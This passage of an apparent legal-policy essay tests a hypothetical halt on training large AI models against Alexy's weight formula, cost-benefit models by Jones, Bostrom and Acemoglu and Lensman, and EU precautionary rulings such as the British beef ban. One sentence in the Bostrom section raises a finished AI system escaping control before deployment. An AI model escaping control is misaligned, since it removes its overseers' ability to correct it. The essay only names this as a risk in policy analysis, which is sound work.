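Reliability is also different from probability. The invented figures assume everyone knows that the test measure lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, so the premises are certain and R is 1. The judge has to account for the low probability when grading seriousness. If the judge grades a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies as serious, the score is 4 to 4 and the measure stands. If the judge grades it as light because the disaster is unlikely, the score is 4 to 1 and the measure fails. Alexy's scale doesn't determine which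 grade is right.

The German Constitutional Court dealt with probability more directly in the ruling that Gorzoni analyzes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a court in Düsseldorf allowed the police to collect data on about 5.2 million people and search it for possible terrorists. A Moroccan student challenged the decision. The Constitutional Court held that the police need a lower probability of harm when the threatened harm is graver and the intrusion lighter. It required a concrete danger but not an immediate one, because the police might act too late if they had to wait for an immediate danger. A general threat of terrorism was not enough to justify such a serious intrusion.

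By the same reasoning, a general fear of AI would not justify the test measure, and a government would have to describe a specific danger. But the court also gave weight to how many of the people covered by the search had done nothing to arouse suspicion. The test measure is easier to defend in this respect, because it applies only to developers who want to carry out the activity that creates the risk.

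### Would nine grades help?

Alexy also proposes a finer scale that divides each of the three grades of seriousness into three. The values double at each step, from 1 for a very light interference to 256 for a very serious one. He thinks lawyers can understand nine grades but not 27, since nobody would know what a "seriously slightly moderate" interference was.

The test measure fares better on the finer scale if a judge grades the catastrophe above the restriction. Suppose the catastrophe scores 256 for seriousness, the restriction is one step lower at 128, and the abstract weights are equal. On plausible premises, the interests tie at 128 and the measure stands. On the weakest premises, the catastrophe scores 64 and the measure fails. If the restriction is two steps below the catastrophe, at 64, the measure stands on both sets of premises. The outcome can depend on whether a judge calls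 the restriction "less serious" or "moderately serious".

The maximum is still a problem because one person's life imprisonment, Alexy's example of a very serious interference, already gets the highest grade. If twice as many deaths were twice as serious, a scale that doubled at each step would need about 33 steps to get from one death to 8 billion. Alexy also says judges could use more grades for reliability. With nine, from 1 down to 1/256, a catastrophe on the weakest premises would again score no more than a very light harm that was certain.

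A note in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* allows the more drastic solution of giving an interest infinite abstract weight, which makes it an absolute constraint. If human survival had infinite weight, the test measure would pass the balancing stage, but so would a permanent ban based on premises that were merely not evidently false. An opponent could also argue that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. The interests on both sides would then have infinite weight, and the formula would give no answer.

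### Applying the formula to the AI Act

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, adapt Alexy's formula to a draft of the EU's AI Act. Like Ebers, they object that the Act classifies AI systems largely by field of use, and they want regulators to check whether a category suits a particular situation. For a system that sorts people by biometric data, regulators would weigh how much the category's rules interfere with public safety, which the system serves, against the importance of protecting privacy, which the system endangers.

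They give the Act's minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk categories the values 1, 2, 4 and 16, and use the same values for the importance of the endangered interest and for abstract weights. They consider a result between 1 and 4 acceptable. A result below 1 suggests that the rules are too weak, and a result above 4 suggests that they are too strict.

This range allows much stricter measures than Alexy's limit of 1. Novelli and colleagues want to identify "grossly disproportionate" burdens. They take this standard from a British safety principle that requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the extra sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. With equal abstract weights, the test measure failed Alexy's test with results of 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and 4 ÷ 1 = 4, but both results fall within the range that Novelli and colleagues propose as acceptable.

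They also leave out reliability to keep the explanation simple. Without it, the formula does not discount for uncertainty, so a speculative danger scores as high as a documented one. Regulators would therefore need a separate evidence threshold to exclude conjecture.

The result of their worked example depends heavily on the values chosen. They calculate (16 × 4) ÷ (8 × 2) = 4, which is just acceptable, but 8 is not on their scale for the endangered interest. With 4, the next value down, the result is 8 and the rules are too strict. With 16, the next value up, the result is 2 and the rules are acceptable.

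Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix binding numerical values for EU rights in advance, and note that attempts to rank those rights strictly have failed. A supporter of the test measure therefore cannot assume that EU law gives life four times the abstract weight of business freedom. Novelli and colleagues suggest that the European Commission could set the abstract weights when it implements the Act. That would partly answer the objection in *Robert Alexy’s balancing* (Peixoto) that Alexy's method gives judges too much power to set weights, but it would give much of that power to the Commission.

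### Can rights share a scale?

Some critics reject weighing interests altogether. *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (Tsakyrakis, 2009) calls proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity in human rights disputes. Critics also object that rights have no common unit of measurement and that talk of weights hides moral judgments. For the test measure, they could reasonably ask what unit would measure both a developer's lost freedom and a danger to people's lives.

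Alexy replies that judges compare such things indirectly, by how important each is under the constitution. This gives them a common point of view, so a rough scale is enough. Gorzoni adds that the scale ranks degrees of harm to rights, not the rights themselves. Alexy also denies that the formula hides moral judgments. Someone has to argue that calling a disabled man a "cripple" is humiliating before judges can take account of the humiliation in the formula. In his view, the formula orders the reasons and shows how they are related, but the reasons must come from legal and moral argument.

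This is a good defense of using the formula as a checklist, but it does not justify the multiplication. Petersen points out that the grades only rank interferences, so a serious one is worse than a moderate one, but nothing shows that it is twice as bad. He says that Alexy could just as well have chosen 1, 10 and 15. With those numbers and equal abstract weights, a version of the test measure that interferes moderately would score 10 against 7.5 for a serious catastrophe on plausible premises, so it would fail instead of tying. With 1, 3 and 9, it would score 3 against 4.5 and stand.

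The formula cannot decide the case without the numbers. Ranking alone shows that a light burden may be imposed to prevent a serious harm if both are certain, but not how much more serious a harm must be to make up for weaker evidence, which is the main question about the test measure.

Petersen does not conclude that balancing is irrational, since people often have to choose between things they cannot measure on one scale. He thinks the real dispute is over whether judges or legislatures should choose. In a later article, *Total Freedom*, Tsakyrakis argues that judges rely on proportionality partly because it eases their anxiety about their own legitimacy, and that we would be better off without it. The German jurist Bernhard Schlink would keep the suitability and necessity stages but drop balancing. The test measure would then stand, even if it cost far more than $2 trillion, as long as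 no milder measure worked equally well.

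## Weighing expected costs and benefits

Alexy's scale gives the death of everyone the same top grade as far smaller harms. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem by counting people. An analyst estimates a measure's benefits and costs, converts both into money or lives, and recommends the measure if the benefits are larger. Courts and regulators already connect this method with proportionality. In *Pfizer*, the judges treated it as a specific form of the principle.

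### What a small reduction in risk is worth

To find the expected value of a choice, an analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The test measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of about 8.2 billion (rounded to 8 billion earlier), the measure saves an expected 8.2 million lives. At a cost of $2 trillion, that is about $244,000 per life.

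To decide whether a measure that saves lives is worth its cost, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that American agencies mainly study how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) reports that the federal government generally uses $10 million.

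The smallest reduction in risk that would justify a measure is its cost divided by the value of all the lives at stake:

break-even reduction = cost ÷ (value of a statistical life × number of people)

The test measure costs $244 for each person on Earth and is assumed to lower that person's chance of dying in the catastrophe by one in a thousand. At $13 million a life, it breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, a fiftieth of the assumed reduction. A worldwide value would be lower because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety. At an assumed $1.5 million a life, the break-even reduction is about 0.016 percentage points, still less than a fifth of the assumed reduction.

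The margin is much smaller if one country pays the full cost and counts only its own citizens. Among 330 million Americans, the measure saves 330,000 expected lives at about $6 million each, slightly below the department's lowest value for a life. Discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones, can reverse the result. Shulman and Thornley note that federal guidance calls for agencies to test an annual rate of 7% as well as 3%. If the country pays now and the protection comes in ten years, the 7% rate cuts the benefit roughly in half, raising the cost per life to about $12 million.

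### When delay also costs lives

The calculation so far counts only money as a cost. If advanced AI would help doctors cure diseases, delaying it would also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the delayed models would prevent 10% of these deaths. A two-year delay would then result in 12 million deaths, compared with the 8.2 million lives that the test measure is expected to save. The measure would therefore fail even if it cost no money. To break even, it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.15 percentage points.

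The 10% is as much an assumption as the 0.1 points, and a supporter of the measure could dispute it. The measure allows developers to train smaller models, which may also help medical researchers, so the delay would lose only the additional lives that the largest models would save. If smaller models could save half of the 12 million, the measure would pass again. Medical progress may also be limited by something other than AI, such as the number of clinical trials hospitals can run. In that case, two years without the best models might delay new cures by much less than two years.

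Counting lives also treats all deaths as equally bad, but people differ in how many years they lose by dying. Suppose the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 40 years, while the patients AI would save are mostly old and would gain ten years each. The measure then saves 328 million years of life and forgoes 120 million, so it passes. Opponents could reply that advanced AI might let everyone live for centuries. If so, the years lost per death would be about equal on both sides, and the 12 million lives lost because of the measure would again outweigh the 8.2 million it saves.

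### Spending on prevention

Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes, even if governments give future generations no weight. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% in a decade. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying within ten years in a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

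In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures including vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using the lowest official value of a life and a 7% discount rate, they value the benefit at $646 billion. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

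The estimate of 0.1 percentage points has little direct support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This illustrates the estimate but is not evidence for it. The estimate does have some room for error, since even on their cautious assumptions the package would break even at about 0.06 percentage points.

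The package consists mostly of public spending, which leaves developers free to continue. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of technologies that would improve and extend their lives. They also reject arguments based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because these would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept such sacrifices. Their method can be used to assess a halt to AI training, but their favorable result for the package does not apply to a halt.

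Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, also leaves future generations out of his main calculation. In his model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, and they can spend part of their income on reducing it. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies this equation:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

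Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, as a multiple of what that person consumes in a year. For an American it is about 180, because those years are valued at $10 million, which is about 180 times average yearly consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

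Jones then solves a fuller version. He assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which by his equations lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Across simulations with many combinations of assumptions, the best share averages above 8%. With his other values unchanged, the best share falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. It reaches zero at a risk of about 0.24%, where even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

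Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, considers Jones's core conclusion beyond dispute but points out that he does not say who would pay. She suggests extending the model to national governments that each contribute in proportion to the size of their economy. But a country that pays for safety protects everyone else too, so each government would prefer to let the others pay.

Jones assumes that AI development continues and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. He does not subtract the value lost if AI arrives late or never. A government could therefore accept his argument for large safety budgets and still reject the test measure because it would delay AI's benefits.

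### How much risk is wealth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones addressed a question closer to the one raised by the test measure. He asked how much risk people should accept if AI would make them far richer but might kill everyone. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who already have a lot.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that people with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 50-fold increase in consumption. If the risk from AI doubles, the best choice in the same model is never to run AI at all. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, which nobody can measure well.

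Jones finds that much more caution is optimal when extra wealth loses its value faster. In these versions of the model, utility has a ceiling, however much people consume. Tom Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends the model in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*. Two of the versions there have ceilings of 7 and 6.5, measured in years of current consumption. If life today is worth 6 on that scale, even unlimited wealth could not justify a chance of extinction above one in seven in the first version, or one in thirteen in the second.

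These models are also easy to get wrong. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had produced wrong results about when to pause AI development. The program had found a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code showed that a pause was optimal for some values where the original code had missed this.

Jones's results favor caution mainly when the benefits of AI are gains in consumption. If AI reduces mortality, he finds that relatively large risks can be worth taking. A ceiling on the value of wealth therefore does little to defend the test measure against the objection that the delay will kill people.

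### The case for launching soon

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this opponent's argument. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

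(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to about 33%.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* first compares launching immediately with never launching, then calculates how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer, given different starting risks and rates of progress. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about eight months. If it starts at 50%, they should wait 9.4 years. At 1%, the chance assumed for the test measure, they should launch as soon as possible unless the risk falls by 99% a year, in which case they should wait less than two months. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens many of the waits but does not change the result for a 1% risk.

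Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 124 million in two years. If superintelligence would save nearly all of them, a two-year delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 percentage points to break even. This is more than the whole risk of 1.0%, so on these assumptions no safety measure that takes two years could pass a cost-benefit test, even one that made AI perfectly safe.

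The argument therefore depends heavily on how much, and how soon, superintelligence would improve medicine. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has observed a treatment that stops aging, so the benefit is at least as speculative as the catastrophe.

Bostrom also leaves out the people who would live in later centuries if humanity survived. He has said that he would not endorse this restricted standpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

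Even among people now alive, interests differ, and an average over the whole population hides the conflict. A gravely ill patient may have nothing to lose from an early launch, while a healthy teenager can wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off usually favors an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

In Bostrom's simplified model, the best course under many assumptions is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers would learn more during that pause because they could study the real system. On this view, the test measure halts developers too early, before there is a system to study. Supporters of the measure could answer that a finished system can be stolen or escape control before anyone deploys it. Bostrom's model omits that danger because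 it treats catastrophe as the result of a distinct launch.

He lists many ways a pause could go wrong and does not claim that his models settle policy. Work might move to less careful developers, or hardware might keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent. Each of these would either shrink the 0.1-point reduction or lengthen the two-year delay.

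### The value of waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a much more cautious result. It models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may lead to a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it does, half of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. The damage in each of those sectors is one to five times its output.

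Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, the 20% probability falls to about 13% after ten years and 3% after 40. The safest sectors should therefore switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Adoption across the whole economy should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

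Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when something goes wrong, so faster growth increases the harm from being unable to switch back. Faster growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, where a short delay now hardly affects them. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth favors faster adoption.

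The size of the effect is sensitive to the expected growth rate of the damage. The present value of damage that grows forever is the first year's damage divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, this multiplies the first year's damage by about 71 if growth is 2.6% and by 500 if growth is 3.8%, so a small change in expected growth makes the same initial damage count seven times as much. The example therefore supports gradual adoption more strongly than it supports any particular number of years.

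Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, however few sectors use the technology. Learning would be harder under the test measure. If only very large AI models could cause a catastrophe and nobody trains one, a year without a catastrophe provides no evidence about their danger. During a halt, people would have to learn in another way, such as through research on smaller models. Acemoglu and Lensman note that some early use may be worthwhile if it helps society learn.

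Their result about private companies depends less on these details. A company that bears only part of the harm it might cause will adopt the technology too early. A tax on each sector's use could correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about the damage in every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a cruder policy can also improve on no regulation. Under this policy, regulators let the less dangerous sectors adopt the technology freely and bar the most dangerous ones from using it until the risk is low enough. In this model, a strict measure passes a cost-benefit test because waiting preserves the option to turn back.

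### Special treatment for catastrophes

The models above multiply losses by probabilities and give catastrophes no extra weight. Sunstein is generally a critic of precaution but has considered special rules for catastrophic harm. The rule usually proposed is maximin, under which a regulator chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The Lawfare article on catastrophic risk suggested this rule for AI.

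Maximin makes the most sense under pure Knightian uncertainty, when regulators have no probabilities. If they know the probabilities, ignoring them seems wasteful. A person who always followed maximin would never cross a street, since the worst outcome of crossing is death. The rule is easier to accept when the worst outcome is extreme and avoiding it requires little sacrifice, as when a safeguard with few drawbacks removes a danger whose probability nobody can estimate.

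The maximin rule gives little support to the test measure, because everyone might die with or without it. The measure still leaves a 0.9% chance of catastrophe. All four options in the invented table have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them. It would favor only a policy that ruled out extinction entirely. Even a perfect ban on AI would not do that if AI might have prevented another disaster, such as an engineered plague.

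A more useful exception would give deaths in a catastrophe extra weight. A society that loses 1% of its people can rebuild, whereas extinction leaves nobody to recover and prevents all later generations from existing. In the example where delay causes 12 million deaths, the test measure breaks even if each death in the catastrophe counts for about one and a half deaths from delay. Anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations is even half as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today would therefore accept the measure. That is far less weight on future people than in the arguments that Shulman and Thornley reject as too demanding.

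Uncertainty about the size of a disaster can be another reason for extra caution. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by the economist Martin Weitzman and others on how the risk of rare disasters affects cost-benefit analysis. Ordinary averages can mislead when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that very large losses remain fairly likely compared with smaller ones. Suppose the chance of losing 10 lives is 1 in 10, the chance of losing 100 is 1 in 100, and so on. Each step adds one expected death, so the expected total grows without limit if the steps never end.

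The series above has to stop, because no disaster can kill more than the 8.2 billion people now alive. At that size, the series has added only about ten expected deaths. The expected loss becomes infinite, and would justify any expense, only if the analyst counts an unlimited number of future people or assumes that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Whether a fat tail dominates the analysis depends partly on what the analyst chooses to value and partly on the evidence about the tail. Estimating the tail carefully may be important for ordinary disasters, such as an AI failure that shuts down hospitals. For extinction, the size of the loss is already known, and the difficulty is estimating its probability.

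### Tiny and invented probabilities

Expected-value analysis can also justify too much precaution. If each life is valued at $13 million, a restriction that costs $2 trillion breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 53,000. A restriction that costs $2 billion needs to lower it by only 1 in 53 million. Nobody can distinguish a probability of 1 in 53 million from one a thousand times smaller, so an advocate of the cheaper restriction can propose whatever number supports it.

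Counting future people makes this worse. Suppose someone claims that a new kind of battery has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a future in which 10^24 people would live. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected loss of a trillion lives, over a hundred times the current population. The calculation would justify banning the battery almost regardless of the ban's drawbacks, even though no evidence supports the claim.

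Some people would therefore ignore any probability below a cut-off, perhaps one in a million. Regulators would then not have to respond to every catastrophe that someone can invent. Most people already do something similar, since they take no precautions against being struck by a meteorite. It is also usually possible to invent a benefit as speculative as the catastrophe. The battery might equally have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving those 10^24 people, and without evidence there is no reason to count only one of the two possibilities.

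But any fixed cut-off is arbitrary, and officials can evade it by dividing a risk into parts. A thousand separate ways for an AI system to cause extinction, each with a one-in-a-million probability, add up to a chance of about one in a thousand. A regulator who examined each one alone would exclude them all under the cut-off. Dividing a risk by year has the same effect, because a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 may look negligible but amounts to about 1% over a century.

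Regulators would need to apply any cut-off to the total risk from an activity over a long period, and to specify whether it covers the risk itself or the change a measure makes. In the test case, the risk is 1.0% and the measure changes it by only 0.1 percentage points. A cut-off of one in 200 (0.5%) would keep the danger under discussion if applied to the risk itself. If applied to the change, it would make every option in the invented table look useless, since even the permanent ban changes the risk by only 0.15 points.

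The basis for a probability seems to matter more than its size. Engineers can support a one-in-a-million failure rate for an aircraft part with tests and records, while a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe may be little more than a guess. The legal bar on hypothetical risks excludes dangers that have no scientific support. For the remaining dangers, analysts can compare costs and benefits across a range of probabilities and report where the decision changes. The case for a measure is weak if its benefits exceed its costs only near the top of that range, even if the average across the range favors it.

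### Does the practice lean toward permission?

Cost-benefit analysis has supported large safety budgets in Jones's work, slow adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's, and an early launch in Bostrom's. The method does not inherently favor permitting AI, but officials might use it in a way that does.

Governments have to decide, for example, whose lives to count. A government that counts only its own citizens will undervalue protection against a worldwide catastrophe, as the American example showed. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration, by contrast, included harm to people in other countries when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide. They add that countries could share the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one country.

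Officials also tend to have better figures for some effects than for others. A developer can estimate the sales it would lose from a two-year delay, but nobody can measure the chance of extinction. An analyst who leaves out effects without reliable numbers treats them as zero. This understates AI's risks if the analyst omits the catastrophe, and its benefits if the analyst omits medicines that AI might help discover.

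Estimates of compliance costs may also be biased, because developers know the most about these costs and have a reason to exaggerate them when they oppose a rule. Exaggeration would matter little for the test measure. Its $2 trillion cost is equivalent to about 154,000 lives at $13 million each, or 1.3 million at $1.5 million each, while the delay in the medical example would lose 12 million lives. The measure would therefore still fail even if the true cost were only $200 billion. An exaggerated estimate would matter more where costs and benefits are close. If one country paid for the measure alone and the true cost were half the forecast, each American life saved would cost $3 million instead of $6 million.

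Estimates can also miss costs. Gans (2024), in a paper on AI adoption, cites research on medical implants that found patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. If a possible rule can discourage invention, the test measure could burden companies before it took effect, and could also burden companies it did not cover. But a fall in patents does not show how many useful implants patients lost, and some of the abandoned inventions might have been dangerous.

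*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulations, like technologies, as carrying both opportunities and risks. It recommends that regulators of new technologies specify extreme possibilities, both good and bad, and plan to revise their rules as they learn. To apply this to the test measure, regulators would have to estimate how many lives AI might save and how many it might end, and set a date for checking both estimates.

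The most serious bias may lie in deciding what to analyze. If a government requires a cost-benefit analysis only for new restrictions, it can learn that a proposed rule is excessive but not that it has failed to adopt a rule it needs. Shulman and Thornley believe that the United States seriously underspends on preventing catastrophes by the standards its own agencies use for transport and pollution. Jones thinks that society is very likely underinvesting too. If they are right, policy on catastrophic risks is permissive because the usual method isn't applied to them, and applying it would make policy stricter in at least some respects.

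### Which numbers decide the result

Some inputs affect the result for the test measure far more than others. The following table uses a value of $13 million per life and changes one input at a time, starting from the example in which the measure fails because advanced AI would prevent 10% of yearly deaths.

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the measure breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 0.10 points | About 0.15 points |
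| Length of the delay | 2 years | About 16 months |
| Share of yearly deaths that the delayed models would prevent | 10% | About 6.7% |
| Weight of a death in the catastrophe, compared with a death from delay | 1 | About 1.5 |
| Financial cost | $2 trillion | None: the measure fails even at zero cost |
| Value of a statistical life | $13 million | None: the measure fails at any value |

The value of a statistical life matters only when the numbers of lives saved and lost are nearly equal. If the delayed models would prevent 6% of yearly deaths, the delay would result in 7.2 million deaths, and the measure would still save a net one million lives. At a cost of $2 million per net life saved, the measure would pass a cost-benefit test if a life is valued at $13 million but fail if it is valued at $1.5 million.

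The result also depends on the starting risk of 1.0%, if the measure removes a tenth of whatever risk exists. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, the test measure would lower the risk by 0.5 points and save 41 million expected lives, more than three times as many as the delay would lose. At 0.5%, it would save about 4 million and clearly fail the cost-benefit test. A more precise estimate of the $2 trillion would therefore be much less useful to a government deciding whether to adopt the measure than evidence about how dangerous the largest models are, how much a safety case reduces that danger, and which medical advances depend on training them.

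## How strictly courts review precautionary measures

The cost-benefit result for the test measure reversed when a few uncertain assumptions changed. A court reviewing the measure might not have to decide which assumptions are right, because EU judges usually ask only whether a decision that required political or scientific judgment was clearly wrong. They can uphold a measure even if they would have struck a different balance.

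### The "manifestly inappropriate" standard

*The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), a European Court of Justice judgment on British beef exports, shows that courts can enforce the proportionality test much less strictly than they state it. The Court set out all three stages of the test, but held that in agricultural policy, where the Treaty gives political responsibility to the EU institutions, a measure is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective.

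The difference matters for the test measure, which is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents if advanced AI would prevent 10% of yearly deaths, but fewer if AI would prevent 6%. A judge who weighed the interests independently would have to choose between these forecasts. Under the lenient standard, the judge would only have to accept that a reasonable legislature could believe the lower one. The measure would be at serious risk of being struck down only if it made no sense under any defensible forecast, for instance because it exempted the largest models.

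Defenders of this restraint usually argue that judges are neither elected nor scientists. The EU's lower court, the General Court, followed *Pfizer* in its 2018 judgment on insecticides that harm bees, leaving the political institutions to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Judges can still check the evidence and the procedure.

### Legislature, Commission and member states

Courts give the EU's legislature the most latitude, which protects weak laws as well as strict ones. In the French case *Blaise*, activists damaged glyphosate weedkillers in a shop. When prosecutors charged them, they argued that the EU's pesticide law was too weak to satisfy the precautionary principle, partly because the company seeking approval supplies the evidence that its own product is safe. The French court asked the European Court of Justice whether the law was valid.

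The Court ruled in 2019 that precaution requires the legislature to create a system that gives authorities enough information to assess the risks. It found nothing that made the law invalid. Paulini (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, objects that the Court never applied this requirement concretely. In her view, it tested only whether the law was adequate in general and ignored problems in how officials had applied it.

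The European Commission also has wide discretion. Judges look for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of its authority. But the Commission often acts under powers the legislature has delegated to it, so judges must also check that it has met the conditions attached to them. In the beef case, the Court examined whether the law allowed emergency measures, and whether they could cover exports outside the EU, before considering proportionality.

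Member states get the least latitude when they restrict trade within the EU. A national ban can shut out products that are lawful elsewhere in the single market, and foreign producers have no vote in the country that adopts it. The Court ruled against the Netherlands over its restrictions on foods with added vitamins. It expected the Netherlands to identify the possible harm to health and then assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest international research.

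All three can invoke the precautionary principle well beyond environmental policy. Paulini recounts that the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) went further in *Artegodan* (2002) than in *Pfizer*. It called precaution a general principle of EU law that should help secure a high level of health, environmental and consumer protection in all EU policies.

### The British beef ban

In March 1996, scientists advising the British government said that exposure to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") was the most likely explanation for a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. A week later, the European Commission banned the export of British cattle, beef and derived products to every other country.

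The National Farmers' Union and nine companies challenged the ban in the English High Court, which referred the question to the European Court of Justice. They argued that existing safeguards were sufficient and that milder measures were available, such as labelling or certifying meat from herds that had no cases of BSE and had eaten no animal protein. They also argued that, for beef exported outside the EU, a ban on re-importing it would have been enough. The British government called the danger of re-importation largely illusory.

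The Commission had also gone further than its scientific advisers. The EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. It recommended removing the bones from the meat of older cattle, restricting animal-based feed and continuing research. One member added a statement that tests on material from only nine cattle could not show that muscle meat was safe. The Court relied on this statement when it upheld the ban on meat.

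The Court also doubted that the milder safeguards worked. British inspectors began unannounced visits to slaughterhouses only in May 1995 and found that a significant proportion were breaking the rules. Without a reliable system for tagging cattle and tracking their movements, nobody could be certain that a calf's mother was free of BSE. A government defending the test measure could make a similar argument against reporting duties if it had evidence that developers reported late or incompletely.

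The Court otherwise deferred to the Commission. It said that import controls could not wholly prevent beef from returning to the EU, but it did not compare the other alternatives one by one. It acknowledged that the United Kingdom had suggested some, and held that the Commission's response was not manifestly inappropriate given the seriousness of the risk and the urgency of the situation. Nor did it weigh the farmers' losses against the expected protection, although its own statement of the principle included balancing. In its reasoning on proportionality, the Court mentioned neither the sheep exporters' complaint that ferries had stopped carrying sheep because the trade was unprofitable without cattle, nor the support package of about 2.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) that the Commission had cited.

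The Court gave weight to the fact that the ban was temporary. The Commission had described it as an emergency measure and promised to review it after further scientific study, though it set no end date. The Court judged the ban by what was known when the Commission adopted it. The Commission later lifted the ban on exporting bull semen after a new scientific opinion, but the Court still found the original ban justified, because in March 1996 nobody had ruled out transmission from parent to offspring.

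The case is a strong precedent for acting quickly under uncertainty, but the uncertainty was narrower than it is for AI. People had already fallen ill with a fatal disease, and the open question was whether beef had caused it. With the test measure, both the harm and its cause are still in the future.

### The neonicotinoid restrictions

Later judgments explain in more detail how carefully the Commission must prepare a restriction. In 2013 the Commission barred most outdoor uses of three neonicotinoid insecticides on about 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers, to protect bees. Three new studies had prompted a review. In one, honeybees that received a non-lethal dose were less able to return to their hive. In another, treated bumblebee colonies produced 85% fewer new queens. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then reassessed the substances in about eight months.

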